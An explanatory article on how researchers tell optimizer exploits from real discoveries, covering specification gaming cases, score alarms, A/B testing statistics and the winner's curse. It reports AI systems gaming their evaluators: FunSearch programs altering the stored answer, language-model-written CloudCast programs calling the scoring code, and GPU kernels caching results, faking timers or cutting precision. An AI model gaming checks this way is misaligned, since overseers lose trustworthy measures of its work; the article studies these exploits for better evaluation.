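# How researchers tell optimizer exploits from genuine discoveries

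## The problem of judging a surprising optimized result

Engineers and scientists often leave part of a design problem to an optimizer, a procedure that searches for high-scoring solutions. Optimizers have produced antennas, robot gaits, game strategies and mathematical constructions. Occasionally one returns a result much better or stranger than anyone expected. The researchers then have to work out whether it is a real discovery or scored well because of a mistake in whatever computed the score. The two look alike at first, because both are high-scoring solutions that the researchers would not have thought of themselves.

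### Optimizer, candidate and evaluator

An optimizer repeatedly proposes a candidate solution, an evaluator scores it, and the optimizer uses the score to decide what to propose next. The evaluator may be a simulator, a suite of software tests, a game, a trained model, a proof checker or a laboratory measurement.

The oldest optimizers discussed here are evolutionary algorithms, which copy high-scoring candidates with small random changes and discard the rest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot. The candidates are the robot's controllers, and each one's score is how far the robot walks before it falls. The controllers that take the robot farthest become the parents of the next generation. In reinforcement learning, the candidate is a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and the score is the total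 numerical reward it collects.

A language model can also generate the candidates in an optimization loop. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used one to write and revise short programs for the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Each program assigned every point a priority, a fixed procedure used the priorities to build a set, and the evaluator checked whether the set met the no-three-on-a-line condition.

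These optimizers receive only the score, not the researcher's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls optimization "agnostic to human intent." *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without putting the block on the blue one.

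A candidate can reach an extreme score by doing the task unusually well, perhaps by a method that people overlooked or ruled out, or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring that rewards something other than doing the task well. Human designers rarely find either kind of solution because habit and common sense keep them near solutions they already understand. A search without those habits covers more ground, and a stronger search finds more of both kinds. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way around a slightly wrong specification, where a poorer algorithm would have found something close to the intended solution.

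In one task in the dungeon game NetHack, the player must find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier learning methods often failed at this, but a newer agent succeeded in a record 40% of attempts. It did so from the first level, by eating a monster that causes hallucinations. Every creature on the screen then changed its appearance at random, and the scoring code counted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one. Earlier algorithms had never found this route. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent's developers guessed that their method found it because it explored more deeply, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

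FunSearch's loop, which selects programs by their scores, produced both a genuine discovery and exploits. Its programs for the cap set problem contained a symmetry that the researchers had not known about. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions and obtained the largest improvement in the problem's lower bound in 20 years. Alex Novikov, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues about programs that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

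Surprise does little to distinguish exploits from genuine discoveries. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. A bug can differ from expectations as much as a breakthrough does. Even the person who wrote the algorithm may be surprised, because for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

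### Five possible verdicts

An **exploit** is a candidate whose high score depends on a flaw or gap in the evaluator and would vanish if the score measured what the researchers intended. The flipped Lego block is an exploit because flipping it would earn no credit if the arm were scored only on whether the red block rests on the blue one.

A **lucky winner** can appear even when the evaluator has no flaw. Many evaluators are noisy because they involve chance, as in some games, or test a random sample of cases. If someone tosses 1,000 fair coins ten times each, there is about a 62% chance that at least one lands heads every time. That coin would rank first despite being no different from the others. Similarly, when an optimizer scores thousands of candidates with a noisy evaluator and reports the best one, the reported score tends to be too high, even if every measurement was fair.

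A **rediscovery** is correct and does what it appears to do, but somebody had already found it, unknown to the people who ran the search. For example, a program that designed quantum optics experiments found a technique from the early 1990s that its developer had never heard of. The evaluator cannot catch this because its score measures only how well a candidate works. A rediscovery can also be partly new, as when an old technique proves useful in a setting where nobody had tried it.

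A **genuine discovery** achieves what the evaluator's designers meant it to measure, in a way they did not expect.

The remaining case is a **valid solution that nobody wants**. It does the task and passes a sound evaluator, but it has a drawback or danger that the score doesn't measure.

### The tokamak controller

The best-documented solution of this last kind comes from nuclear fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines very hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma is unstable, so a control system must keep adjusting the voltages on the magnetic coils. *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tracey, 2023) explains that engineers usually first choose which combination of coils will control each quantity, such as the plasma's current or its vertical position, and then tune a separate feedback loop for each. Their choice of coils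 therefore contains much engineering knowledge that they don't have to write down anywhere else.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced this arrangement with one neural network that set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it in a simulator. The reward measured how closely the plasma matched its targets for current, position and shape, with a large penalty for breaking an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current. They specified little else in the reward, so that the algorithm could find its own method. They then ran the trained network, without further adjustment, on the TCV, a research tokamak at EPFL's Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne.

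The controller worked on the real fusion reactor. In one demonstration, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimeters in the shape. The team had considered 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimeters reasonable targets. A controller that only exploited errors in the simulator would have failed here. Freethink's *First AI controls plasma inside fusion reactor* repeats a remark from New Scientist by Federico Felici of EPFL, who said the controller "just used the magnetic cores in a completely different way". Degrave and colleagues describe one such difference, in which the network drove the plasma current with a varying mixture of two types of coil that existing designs usually keep strictly separate.

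Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, gave more details in a 2023 interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. The first learned controller to hold a stable plasma, which it did for two seconds, used coils that the machine's builders had installed for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the system, so no human engineer would have done it, and the EPFL physicists had not expected it to work. They agreed that the controller had found a new control strategy, but they asked the team never to use it again because they feared that the machine would eventually break. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new controller stabilized the plasma without the strain. The published paper does not mention mechanical strain, so the account of the strain rests on Riedmiller's recollection.

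Researchers continued to use the approach after the episode. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to magnetic control on another tokamak.

The physicists accepted that the strategy was real but refused to use it. Dismissing the two seconds of stable plasma as a measurement error would have been a factual mistake. Their refusal to run the controller again was a separate judgment about how much risk they were willing to take.

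### How intent draws the line

The same coil voltages from the tokamak controller can count as an exploit or a success, depending on how the goal is described. The physicists surely wanted a stable plasma in a machine that would survive the experiment, and a reward that included mechanical strain would have scored this controller badly. If that was the goal, the controller exploited a missing penalty in the evaluator. But the controller succeeded if the goal was to find out whether a neural network could stabilize the plasma, which was the open question at the time.

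Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about learning algorithms in general. Someone who develops such algorithms and tests them on video games wants to know whether they can reach a high score, so a loophole is a good sign because it shows that the algorithm can find novel ways to meet an objective. The same ability is a problem for someone who needs the Lego blocks stacked. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and Move 37 at the other. Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo, startled experts and proved pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues add that there is no objective way to distinguish between the two kinds of solution.

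Move 37 is an easy case to judge because the rules of Go define winning, and players want to win under those rules. An evaluator that checks for a win therefore measures exactly what is intended. Few engineering goals are specified so completely.

The case of a simulated walking robot falls closer to the middle, between exploit and discovery. Benchmarks normally end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, on the assumption that it has fallen. One group removed that rule to see which gaits would appear in a search that rewarded variety. They recorded how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed that a walking robot could not reach zero. The robot fell over and slid forward on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues list the case among exploits of the environment. That label is right for a designer who needs the robot to walk upright,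 but the hip gait was a finding for the group, who wanted to learn which gaits the rule had excluded.

This makes the verdict relative to a purpose, but not arbitrary. Once a researcher has fixed what the score should measure, whether a candidate achieves it is a question of fact that tests can answer. But people seldom define the purpose completely beforehand. Nobody specified that the tokamak network should avoid damaging the machine, because human engineers do so without being told. Researchers notice such unstated intentions only when a result violates them, and by then they may have a stake in the result. They can interpret the original goal generously to count a loophole as a discovery, or narrowly to dismiss an inconvenient oddity. Writing down in advance what would count as success limits both kinds of reinterpretation, though it cannot cover assumptions that never occurred to anyone.

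### Two errors and a base rate

A researcher judging a surprising result can make two kinds of mistake. **Wrong acceptance** is treating an exploit, a lucky winner or a rediscovery as a new discovery. **Wrong rejection** is dismissing a genuine discovery as an exploit or an error.

How often each happens depends partly on the check and partly on the **base rate**, the share of surprising results of a given kind that turn out to be genuine, before anyone checks them. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of genuine results that pass a check, and *f* for the share of all other results that pass it. The share of accepted results that are genuine is then

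*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 surprising results are genuine. A lenient check passes 90% of the genuine ones and 10% of the rest. A stricter version passes 60% and 2%.

| | Lenient check | Strict check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine results accepted | 45 | 30 |
| Genuine results rejected | 5 | 20 |
| Other results accepted | 95 | 19 |
| Other results rejected | 855 | 931 |
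| Share of accepted results that are genuine | 32% | 61% |

Two thirds of the results the lenient check accepts are false, even though the check sounds accurate, because false results were so common to begin with. If half of the 1,000 results had been genuine, 90% of those it accepted would have been genuine. Making the check stricter cuts wrong acceptances from 95 to 19 but raises wrong rejections from 5 to 20. Every check involves this tradeoff at some point, because someone has to decide how large a drop in score, or how odd a behavior, is enough to reject a candidate. A better check can reduce both kinds of error at once, but moving its threshold still reduces one kind and increases the other.

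Whether it is worse to accept an exploit or reject a discovery depends on what people will do with the result. Accepting an exploit is expensive if someone is about to build the design. Rejecting a discovery means losing it, and that mistake is much harder to notice because people rarely return to a result they have dismissed as a bug. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers usually fix the bug and refocus the experiment, and that the surprise is passed on, if at all, as a story told at conferences. This habit also hides how often surprising results are genuine. The two published collections of such stories can't be used to estimate that rate, since their editors chose cases that were interesting.

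Researchers have nine main checks for deciding among the verdicts. A score alarm flags a result that is too good to be plausible. Re-evaluation scores the winner again on fresh samples to see whether its score was luck. A perturbation test changes the evaluator in a small way that should not matter to a genuine solution, to see whether the score holds up. An independent evaluator scores the result by a method that the optimizer had no access to and that does not share the first evaluator's flaws. Null solutions, which are empty, constant, random or otherwise trivial submissions, test the evaluator itself, since they should score badly. Inspection means watching what the candidate does or reading its code, and ablation means removing one part to see whether the performance depends on it. Researchers can also build and measure a design meant for the physical world. Of the nine checks, only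 a literature search can reveal that a result is a rediscovery.

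## Scores that look too good to be true

Researchers usually begin to doubt an optimized result because its score is higher than they thought possible. A score alarm turns this reaction into a rule. Researchers choose a threshold, ideally before the search begins, and investigate every candidate that exceeds it. If the threshold is a proven limit, a score above it must involve a mistake somewhere, but a score that only exceeds a threshold based on past experience may be a breakthrough.

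### What sets off an alarm

The strongest alarms rest on a theoretical or physical limit. GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips, have such a limit because a chip can perform only so many operations and move only so many bytes per second. If a kernel must perform *F* operations and move *B* bytes, on a chip that can manage at most *P* operations and *W* bytes per second, its runtime cannot be less than

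max(*F*/*P*, *B*/*W*).

A kernel that has to move 2 gigabytes at 2 terabytes per second needs at least a millisecond. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, estimated minimum times like this for 59 kernel-writing problems given to language models. They flagged any kernel that ran in less than its minimum time, since it could not have done the work. They also had a language model review the code against a description of the required work. Without this filtering, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

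Even a physical limit can be wrong if it includes an assumption about method. The operation count, *F*, is usually for a particular algorithm, so an algorithm that needs fewer operations could legitimately beat the limit. Researchers who rely on limits also catch only the violations they thought to check for. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that placed all the atoms at the same point, because the physicists' energy model did not rule this out. The physicists patched the model, and the next results violated a different physical law.

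A score higher than the known correct answer's also proves that the scoring is wrong. If someone has proved which route through 100 cities is shortest, for example, no program can have found a shorter one. On some benchmarks, trivial outputs have outscored the correct answer. This check works only on problems already solved, so it is more useful for testing an evaluator than for judging a new discovery.

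A sudden jump in the scores is weaker evidence, because real breakthroughs also cause jumps. In one experiment with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, the score measured how closely each program's output matched a target output in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code then gave every program full marks. In a separate experiment, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and some improved their scores nearly tenfold. He measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and these creatures raised it by somersaulting.

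The jumps can be even larger in code optimization. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs in which a coding agent's kernels appeared to be more than 1,000 times faster than the baseline. The test program used the same input on every run, so a kernel could compute the answer once and then return a stored copy. Such a kernel still passed the correctness checks. Flawed evaluation also inflated the speedups that the company Sakana AI announced for its AI-written GPU code.

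Finally, researchers become suspicious when a search solves a hard problem too quickly. The reliability of this sign depends on how accurately they have estimated the problem's difficulty.

### Feldt's aircraft brake

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to write control software for a system that stops landing aircraft. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the system. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer keeps adjusting the brake pressure on the drums. The system must stop aircraft weighing 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arriving at 30 to 100 meters per second, without exceeding what the brakes, aircraft and pilot can withstand. A simulator scored the programs.

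Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, and that they worked even for heavy bombers. The problem might have been easier than he thought, or the evolutionary algorithm might have contained a bug. Nobody could find a bug in the algorithm, so suspicion fell on the physics simulator.

The fault was in the simulator's calculation of the force when the aircraft's hook catches the cable. The computer stored this number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large to fit rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. A program that braked violently enough could therefore produce a calculated force of zero, though the same commands would have put an enormous force on a real aircraft. Because the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot, zero force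 earned full marks.

Ruling out a bug in the search code had made a simulator fault more likely, but the problem might still have been easy. Finding the overflow settled the question, because it explained how such violent braking could earn a perfect score.

A physical limit might have exposed the fault without anyone having to guess how hard the problem was. The most energetic landing in the specification involves about 88 million joules. The brakes have to absorb that energy over the stopping distance, so the average force must be at least the energy divided by the distance. For a 300-meter stop, that minimum is about 290 kilonewtons, so a simulator that reports a force near zero throughout the stop must be wrong. Feldt warned in his 1998 paper that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, because every evolved program depends on it.

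### The CloudCast filter

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, October 2026) used suspiciously high scores to filter results. The paper compared ways of organizing language-model searches on five tasks. In one task, CloudCast, the goal is to write a program that plans cheap data transfers between cloud computing services. A plan that costs *c* dollars scores 1/(1 + *c*), so a score of 0.01 corresponds to $99.

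The researchers read some of the programs and found exploits written by the model Gemini 3.5 Flash. The programs were supposed to plan transfers from the information provided, but one searched the running functions for names such as "eval" and "runner", which would belong to the scoring code. It then tried to use that code to score many plans and keep the best. The best legitimate programs scored about 0.01, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program above 0.015.

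This cutoff is a **score cap**, a rule that rejects high scores without further investigation. Reading the code justified the cap, because judging by the scores alone, the programs above 0.015 could equally have used a new and better algorithm. Once the researchers knew what some of them did, they could use the gap in the scores to sort programs without reading each one.

The cap could still have let exploits through, since "typically" allows for some that scored lower. The researchers judged each search by its best program, so a single exploit at 0.013 would have become that search's result. This probably happened rarely, if at all, because the best scores averaged 0.0098 (margin of error 0.0002) across the 12 basic search methods they compared. But that average would not reveal exploits that scored no higher than the best legitimate programs.

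The cap also limits what the search can discover. A score above 0.015 means a cost below about $66, so the filter would have rejected a real algorithm that cut the lowest legitimate cost by slightly more than a third. The researchers had found no legitimate program close to that. The cap was reasonable for comparing search methods, as they were doing, but someone looking for cheaper transfers would have wanted to read any program that scored above it.

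### Twyman's law and the Bing headline test

Companies that run websites have much more experience with score alarms, because they test thousands of ideas a year and keep the ones that score well. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the current version of a page and others a changed version, then compares a measure such as clicks or revenue. The evaluator is the system that assigns the users and records what they do.

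Analysts in this field follow Twyman's law, which *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) gives as "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." The textbook chapter *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* credits the law to William Anthony Twyman, who measured UK radio and television audiences and apparently never wrote it down.

The law works because analysts know how large real effects usually are. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) estimate that typical gains are below 1% and that gains rarely exceed 2% or 3%. They describe a Wikimedia Foundation test in which rounding the corners of a donation box appeared to reduce the measured response by 15%. The staff found this implausible and asked an outside statistician to look into it. The new version should have supplied half of the recorded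 data throughout the test, but a bug had caused its share to vary between 50% and 100%.

The same researchers doubted a 2023 marketing article that reported, based on 919 visits, that rounded buttons increased clicks by 55%. Before they had their own results, they asked practitioners what to expect, and the highest prediction among 87 experienced respondents was 8.2%. Their three tests, each with about two million users or more, found gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

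An alarm at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, turned out differently. In 2012, an employee suggested making ad headlines longer by adding the first line of the text below them. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and it waited more than six months until an engineer saw that it would be easy to program and started an A/B test. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, says that an alert for excessive revenue went off within a few hours. Such alerts usually mean a serious bug, such as revenue being recorded twice or a broken page that shows only ads.

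This time the gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly harming the main measures of user experience. Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period. According to Kohavi and Thomke, the change was the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

### How much an apparent win should count

The base-rate formula given earlier is a form of Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply in terms of odds. A 10% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. After an idea appears to win a test, the odds that it truly works are

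odds before the test × (chance that a good idea wins / chance that a useless idea wins).

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 10% of ideas are truly good, and that the test detects a good idea 80% of the time, which is called its power. Suppose also that a useless idea has a 2.5% chance of appearing to win. This is half of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, since the other half covers apparent losses. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.025 = 32, and the odds become

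1/9 × 32 = 32/9.

Of every 41 apparent wins, 32 are real and 9 are false, so about 22% are false.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculated this figure for the success rate reported at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. At Microsoft's reported rate of 33%, only 5.9% of wins would be false. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* used 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform to estimate the false share at 18% to 25% with the 5% threshold. That range includes 22%, but it supports the example only loosely, because the study estimated that about 70% of the effects it examined were truly zero, while the example assumes 90%.

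Low power makes an apparent win much less convincing. If the test in the example detected only 20% of good ideas, the likelihood ratio would fall to 8 and 53% of the wins would be false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer apply this reasoning to a published test in which a new page seemed to raise the conversion rate (the share of visitors who took the desired action) by 337%, from 3 of 82 visitors to 12 of 75. A test this small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement of 10%. Even if a third of ideas are good, the odds after the win are 1/2 × 0.03/0.025 = 0.6, so the win is about 63% likely to be false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer had seen tens of thousands of A/B tests and never a gain close to this size.

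These calculations account for luck but assume that the evaluator works. When a score is high enough to raise an alarm, the main alternative to a real improvement is often a bug, so researchers need to compare how often each produces a score that high. Bing ran more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change had an effect as large as the headline change only once every few years, or perhaps once in 30,000 tests. If bugs produced gains that large once in 1,000 tests (an invented figure), there would be 30 false alarms for every real gain, and a gain that large would have only about a 3% chance of being real.

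A good check can overturn those odds. If 95% of real gains but only 1% of bugs would pass an audit of the billing records, passing it multiplies the odds that the gain is real by 95, from 1:30 to 95:30, which is a 76% chance. A second check with the same error rates would raise this above 99% if it did not share the first one's weaknesses. Rerunning the experiment with the same faulty billing code would add almost no evidence, because the bug would still be there.

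### Exploits below the threshold and discoveries above it

A check for suspiciously high scores cannot catch an exploit whose score looks ordinary. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, after checking how they behaved while running and having a language model analyze their code. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required, such as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and convert the result back at the end. If memory traffic limits a kernel's speed, halving the size of each number can at most roughly double that speed. Ordinary optimization can produce a similar gain. In Hari and colleagues' tests, the best setup using GPT-5 produced kernels that were on average 2.07 times as fast as the standard PyTorch library.

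Another 134 submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* replaced the function that measured runtime with one that underreported it. A replacement like this can report any runtime, including a believable one.

A cap is even less reliable if the optimizer can adapt to it. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise again. Lehman and colleagues explain that he had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He then varied the inputs, but programs evolved that performed the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He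 solved the problem by tracking each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The CloudCast researchers avoided this difficulty by applying their cap after the search, when the optimizer could no longer adapt to it. Applying the cap during the search would have favored exploits that scored just below 0.015.

A threshold based on past experience can wrongly reject a breakthrough, which by definition exceeds past experience. If Bing had used a cap, it would have automatically discarded its most profitable idea. Closer inspection can also lead to wrong rejections. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two language models separately examined the code of fast kernels that had survived earlier checks, and both flagged the same six as exploits. Human reviewers cleared two of the six, which had fixed their loop lengths to suit one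 input size, a standard practice in GPU programming. Six kernels are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that two reviewers can make the same mistake.

When a suspicious score is easy to investigate, researchers can do that instead of simply trusting or discarding it. In 2013, Bing tested slightly different text colors on its results page, and users appeared to find what they wanted more often and more quickly. Designers and others doubted that such small changes could matter. Kohavi and Thomke report that Bing repeated the test with 32 million users and got similar results, and that analysts valued the new colors at more than $10 million a year.

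## Winners chosen by luck and re-evaluation on fresh samples

A winner may have been lucky even if its score isn't high enough to look suspicious. Researchers can correct for luck by scoring the winner again on data not used to choose it, or by using a formula to lower its score.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if every candidate's score is an unbiased estimate of its true value, meaning that errors cancel out on average, the winner's score will be too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Many researchers call it the winner's curse, after a similar problem in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

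The proof is short. Let *b* be the candidate with the highest true value and *w* the winner, the one with the highest score. Write *μ* for a true value and *X* for a score. The winner scored at least as high as *b*, so averaging over many repetitions of the search gives

E[*X*<sub>w</sub>] ≥ E[*X*<sub>b</sub>] = *μ*<sub>b</sub> ≥ E[*μ*<sub>w</sub>].

The equality holds because scores are unbiased, and the last step holds because no candidate is truly better than *b*. The winner's average score therefore exceeds its average true value, unless *b* wins every time.

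The bias is greatest when all the candidates are equally good, because luck alone then decides the winner. If the noise is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the winner's score exceeds its true value by these amounts on average:

| Candidates | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average excess | 0.85*s* | 1.5*s* | 2.5*s* | 3.2*s* |

For example, suppose that 1,000 programs can each solve half of all problems, and that each is tested on its own random sample of 100. The standard deviation of each score is 5 percentage points, so the highest score will be about 66%. Noise affects which program wins only if it differs between programs, so if they were all tested on the same unusually easy problems, every score would rise but the ranking wouldn't change.

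Real differences between candidates reduce the bias. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the noise, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the best option wins 73% of the time. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the excess falls to 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

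*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the mistake is in the estimate of how good the chosen option is, not in the choice itself. If all the scores are equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best bet.

### Scoring the winner again

The simplest remedy is to score the winner on a fresh sample and report only the new score. The luck that helped it win does not carry over, so the new score is unbiased. If the two samples are the same size, averaging the new score with the original would bring back half of the bias.

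The fresh sample has to vary whatever could have made the first score lucky. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and repeating the questions averages out that variation. Checking whether a program merely suited the original questions requires new ones.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that luck in the model's answers and luck in the choice of problems both inflated the scores of winning scaffolds. Scaffolds are programs that make a series of calls to a language model, in this case to solve problems from the AIME mathematics contest. The search methods in the study chose scaffolds by their accuracy over three passes through a set of contest problems. When the researchers scored the chosen scaffolds ten times on the same problems, their accuracy fell. On the following year's contest, it fell by more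 than 10 points. Harder problems probably don't explain that whole drop, because a simple scaffold that asked the model several times and took the most common answer lost only about 5 points.

Scoring every candidate this carefully takes many evaluations. Averaging *m* independent evaluations divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*m*, so halving the noise takes four times as many evaluations. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, which scores every candidate with a few evaluations and then re-scores only the most promising. With 50 scaffolds, running three passes on each and ten more on the best ten takes 250 passes, compared with 500 for running ten on every scaffold. The cascade can still drop a good candidate that scored poorly by chance in the first round.

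In a noisy evolutionary search, a lucky score can also block later progress. Suppose a candidate with a true value of 60 scores 70 and becomes the current best. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, a challenger with a true value of 65 has only a 16% chance of scoring above 70. If the search re-scores the current best alongside each challenger, the challenger has a 76% chance of scoring higher.

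It is less clear that stricter rules for replacing the current best improve the final result. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied searches in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better on a small set of questions. Under one alternative rule, a rewrite chosen on half of the questions replaced the current instructions only if it also beat them on the other half. With 16 questions, the final scores under this rule averaged 1.6 points lower than under the simple rule, a difference small enough to be chance. On one task, requiring statistical significance lowered the scores of two models by 7.4 and 12.3 points. With so few questions, a strict rule probably rejects many real improvements.

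### Shrinking the estimate

When a fresh sample is unavailable, researchers can shrink the winner's score toward the average. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, called the prior, and the noise has standard deviation *σ*. The best estimate of the true value of a candidate that scored *x* is

*m* + *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) × (*x* − *m*).

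If the prior standard deviation is 1 and the noise standard deviation is 2, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth. A winner that scored 6 above the mean then has a corrected estimate of 1.2 above the mean. Noise accounts for four fifths of the variance in the scores and therefore, on average, for four fifths of any lead.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of candidates. A candidate that scores 6 has an expected true value of 1.2 whether it beat ten others or a thousand, though a larger search produces such scores more often. The formula can also change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A candidate that scored 2 above the mean, but with noise of 0.5, has a corrected estimate of 1.6, which makes it a better choice than the one that scored 6.

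Hu and Tang tested a version of this correction that estimates the prior's spread and the noise from the search's records. With 16 questions, the winners' measured lead over the other rewrites was on average 5.0 points too high. Shrinking the measured leads brought their average within 0.6 points of the winners' average lead on questions the search had not used.

Shrinkage depends on the prior being right, a serious weakness when the result might be a breakthrough. Under the normal prior in the example, a true value of 6 is practically impossible. Suppose that one candidate in 100 is a breakthrough with a true value of 6, and the rest follow the old prior. A score of 6 then has about a 29% chance of coming from a breakthrough, and the corrected estimate more than doubles, to 2.6. Researchers rarely know how common breakthroughs are, so re-scoring a surprising result on fresh samples is safer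 than correcting its score with a formula.

### Confidence intervals for a winner

An ordinary confidence interval is also misleading for a winner, because it ignores how the researchers chose the candidate. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops corrections that need neither a prior nor new data. They account for the fact that the winner must have scored higher than the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 2, the winner's score comes from a distribution with everything below 2 cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed score the median of that distribution.

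Suppose the winner scored 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the runner-up scored 0, the correction is negligible. If the runner-up scored 2, the estimate falls to 2.7, and if it scored 2.9, to about −3.8. A near tie leaves the winner's true value so uncertain that this method alone is of little use. Andrews and colleagues therefore combine it with wider intervals that hold for all the candidates at once, which limits how extreme the result can be.

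They applied their corrections to an experiment on charitable giving, and the corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the conventional confidence interval. *Valuing Winners* (2026) objects that removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable, sometimes so much that a decision-maker can no longer tell whether the winner is worth adopting.

These methods assume a fixed list of candidates, but an optimizer usually creates new ones based on earlier scores, so researchers must first stop the search and freeze a shortlist. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for tuned language models in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They repeatedly split a separate pool of questions, using one part to weight the shortlisted candidates and the other to score them. Reporting the top candidate's score on the whole pool gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on average than their method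 did across four sets of tests, partly because their method spreads weight over several candidates instead of choosing one.

### When a fresh sample stops being fresh

A sample stops being fresh once someone uses it to make a choice. If researchers re-score ten finalists on new data and report the best of the new scores, that score is again the maximum of ten noisy numbers. They need a third sample to estimate the winner's true value.

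A search that repeatedly uses the same sample inflates scores much more than picking the best of several independent attempts. Suppose a program guesses the answers to 16 yes-or-no questions. The best of 17 independent sets of guesses would get about 11.5 right on average. Now suppose a search starts with one set of guesses, changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. After the same 17 evaluations it would have all 16 right, but it would still be guessing on any new question.

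Hu and Tang measured this effect by scoring instructions both on the questions that guided the search and on 600 that the search never used. In their preregistered runs with 16 guiding questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 guiding questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The next table shows searches that began with instructions or programs that already worked well. Both tasks involve sorting short texts into categories, and GEPA is a widely used program for improving prompts.

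| Search and task | Apparent gain, 16 questions | Gain on unused questions | Apparent gain, 256 questions | Gain on unused questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rewriting, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Self-rewriting, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

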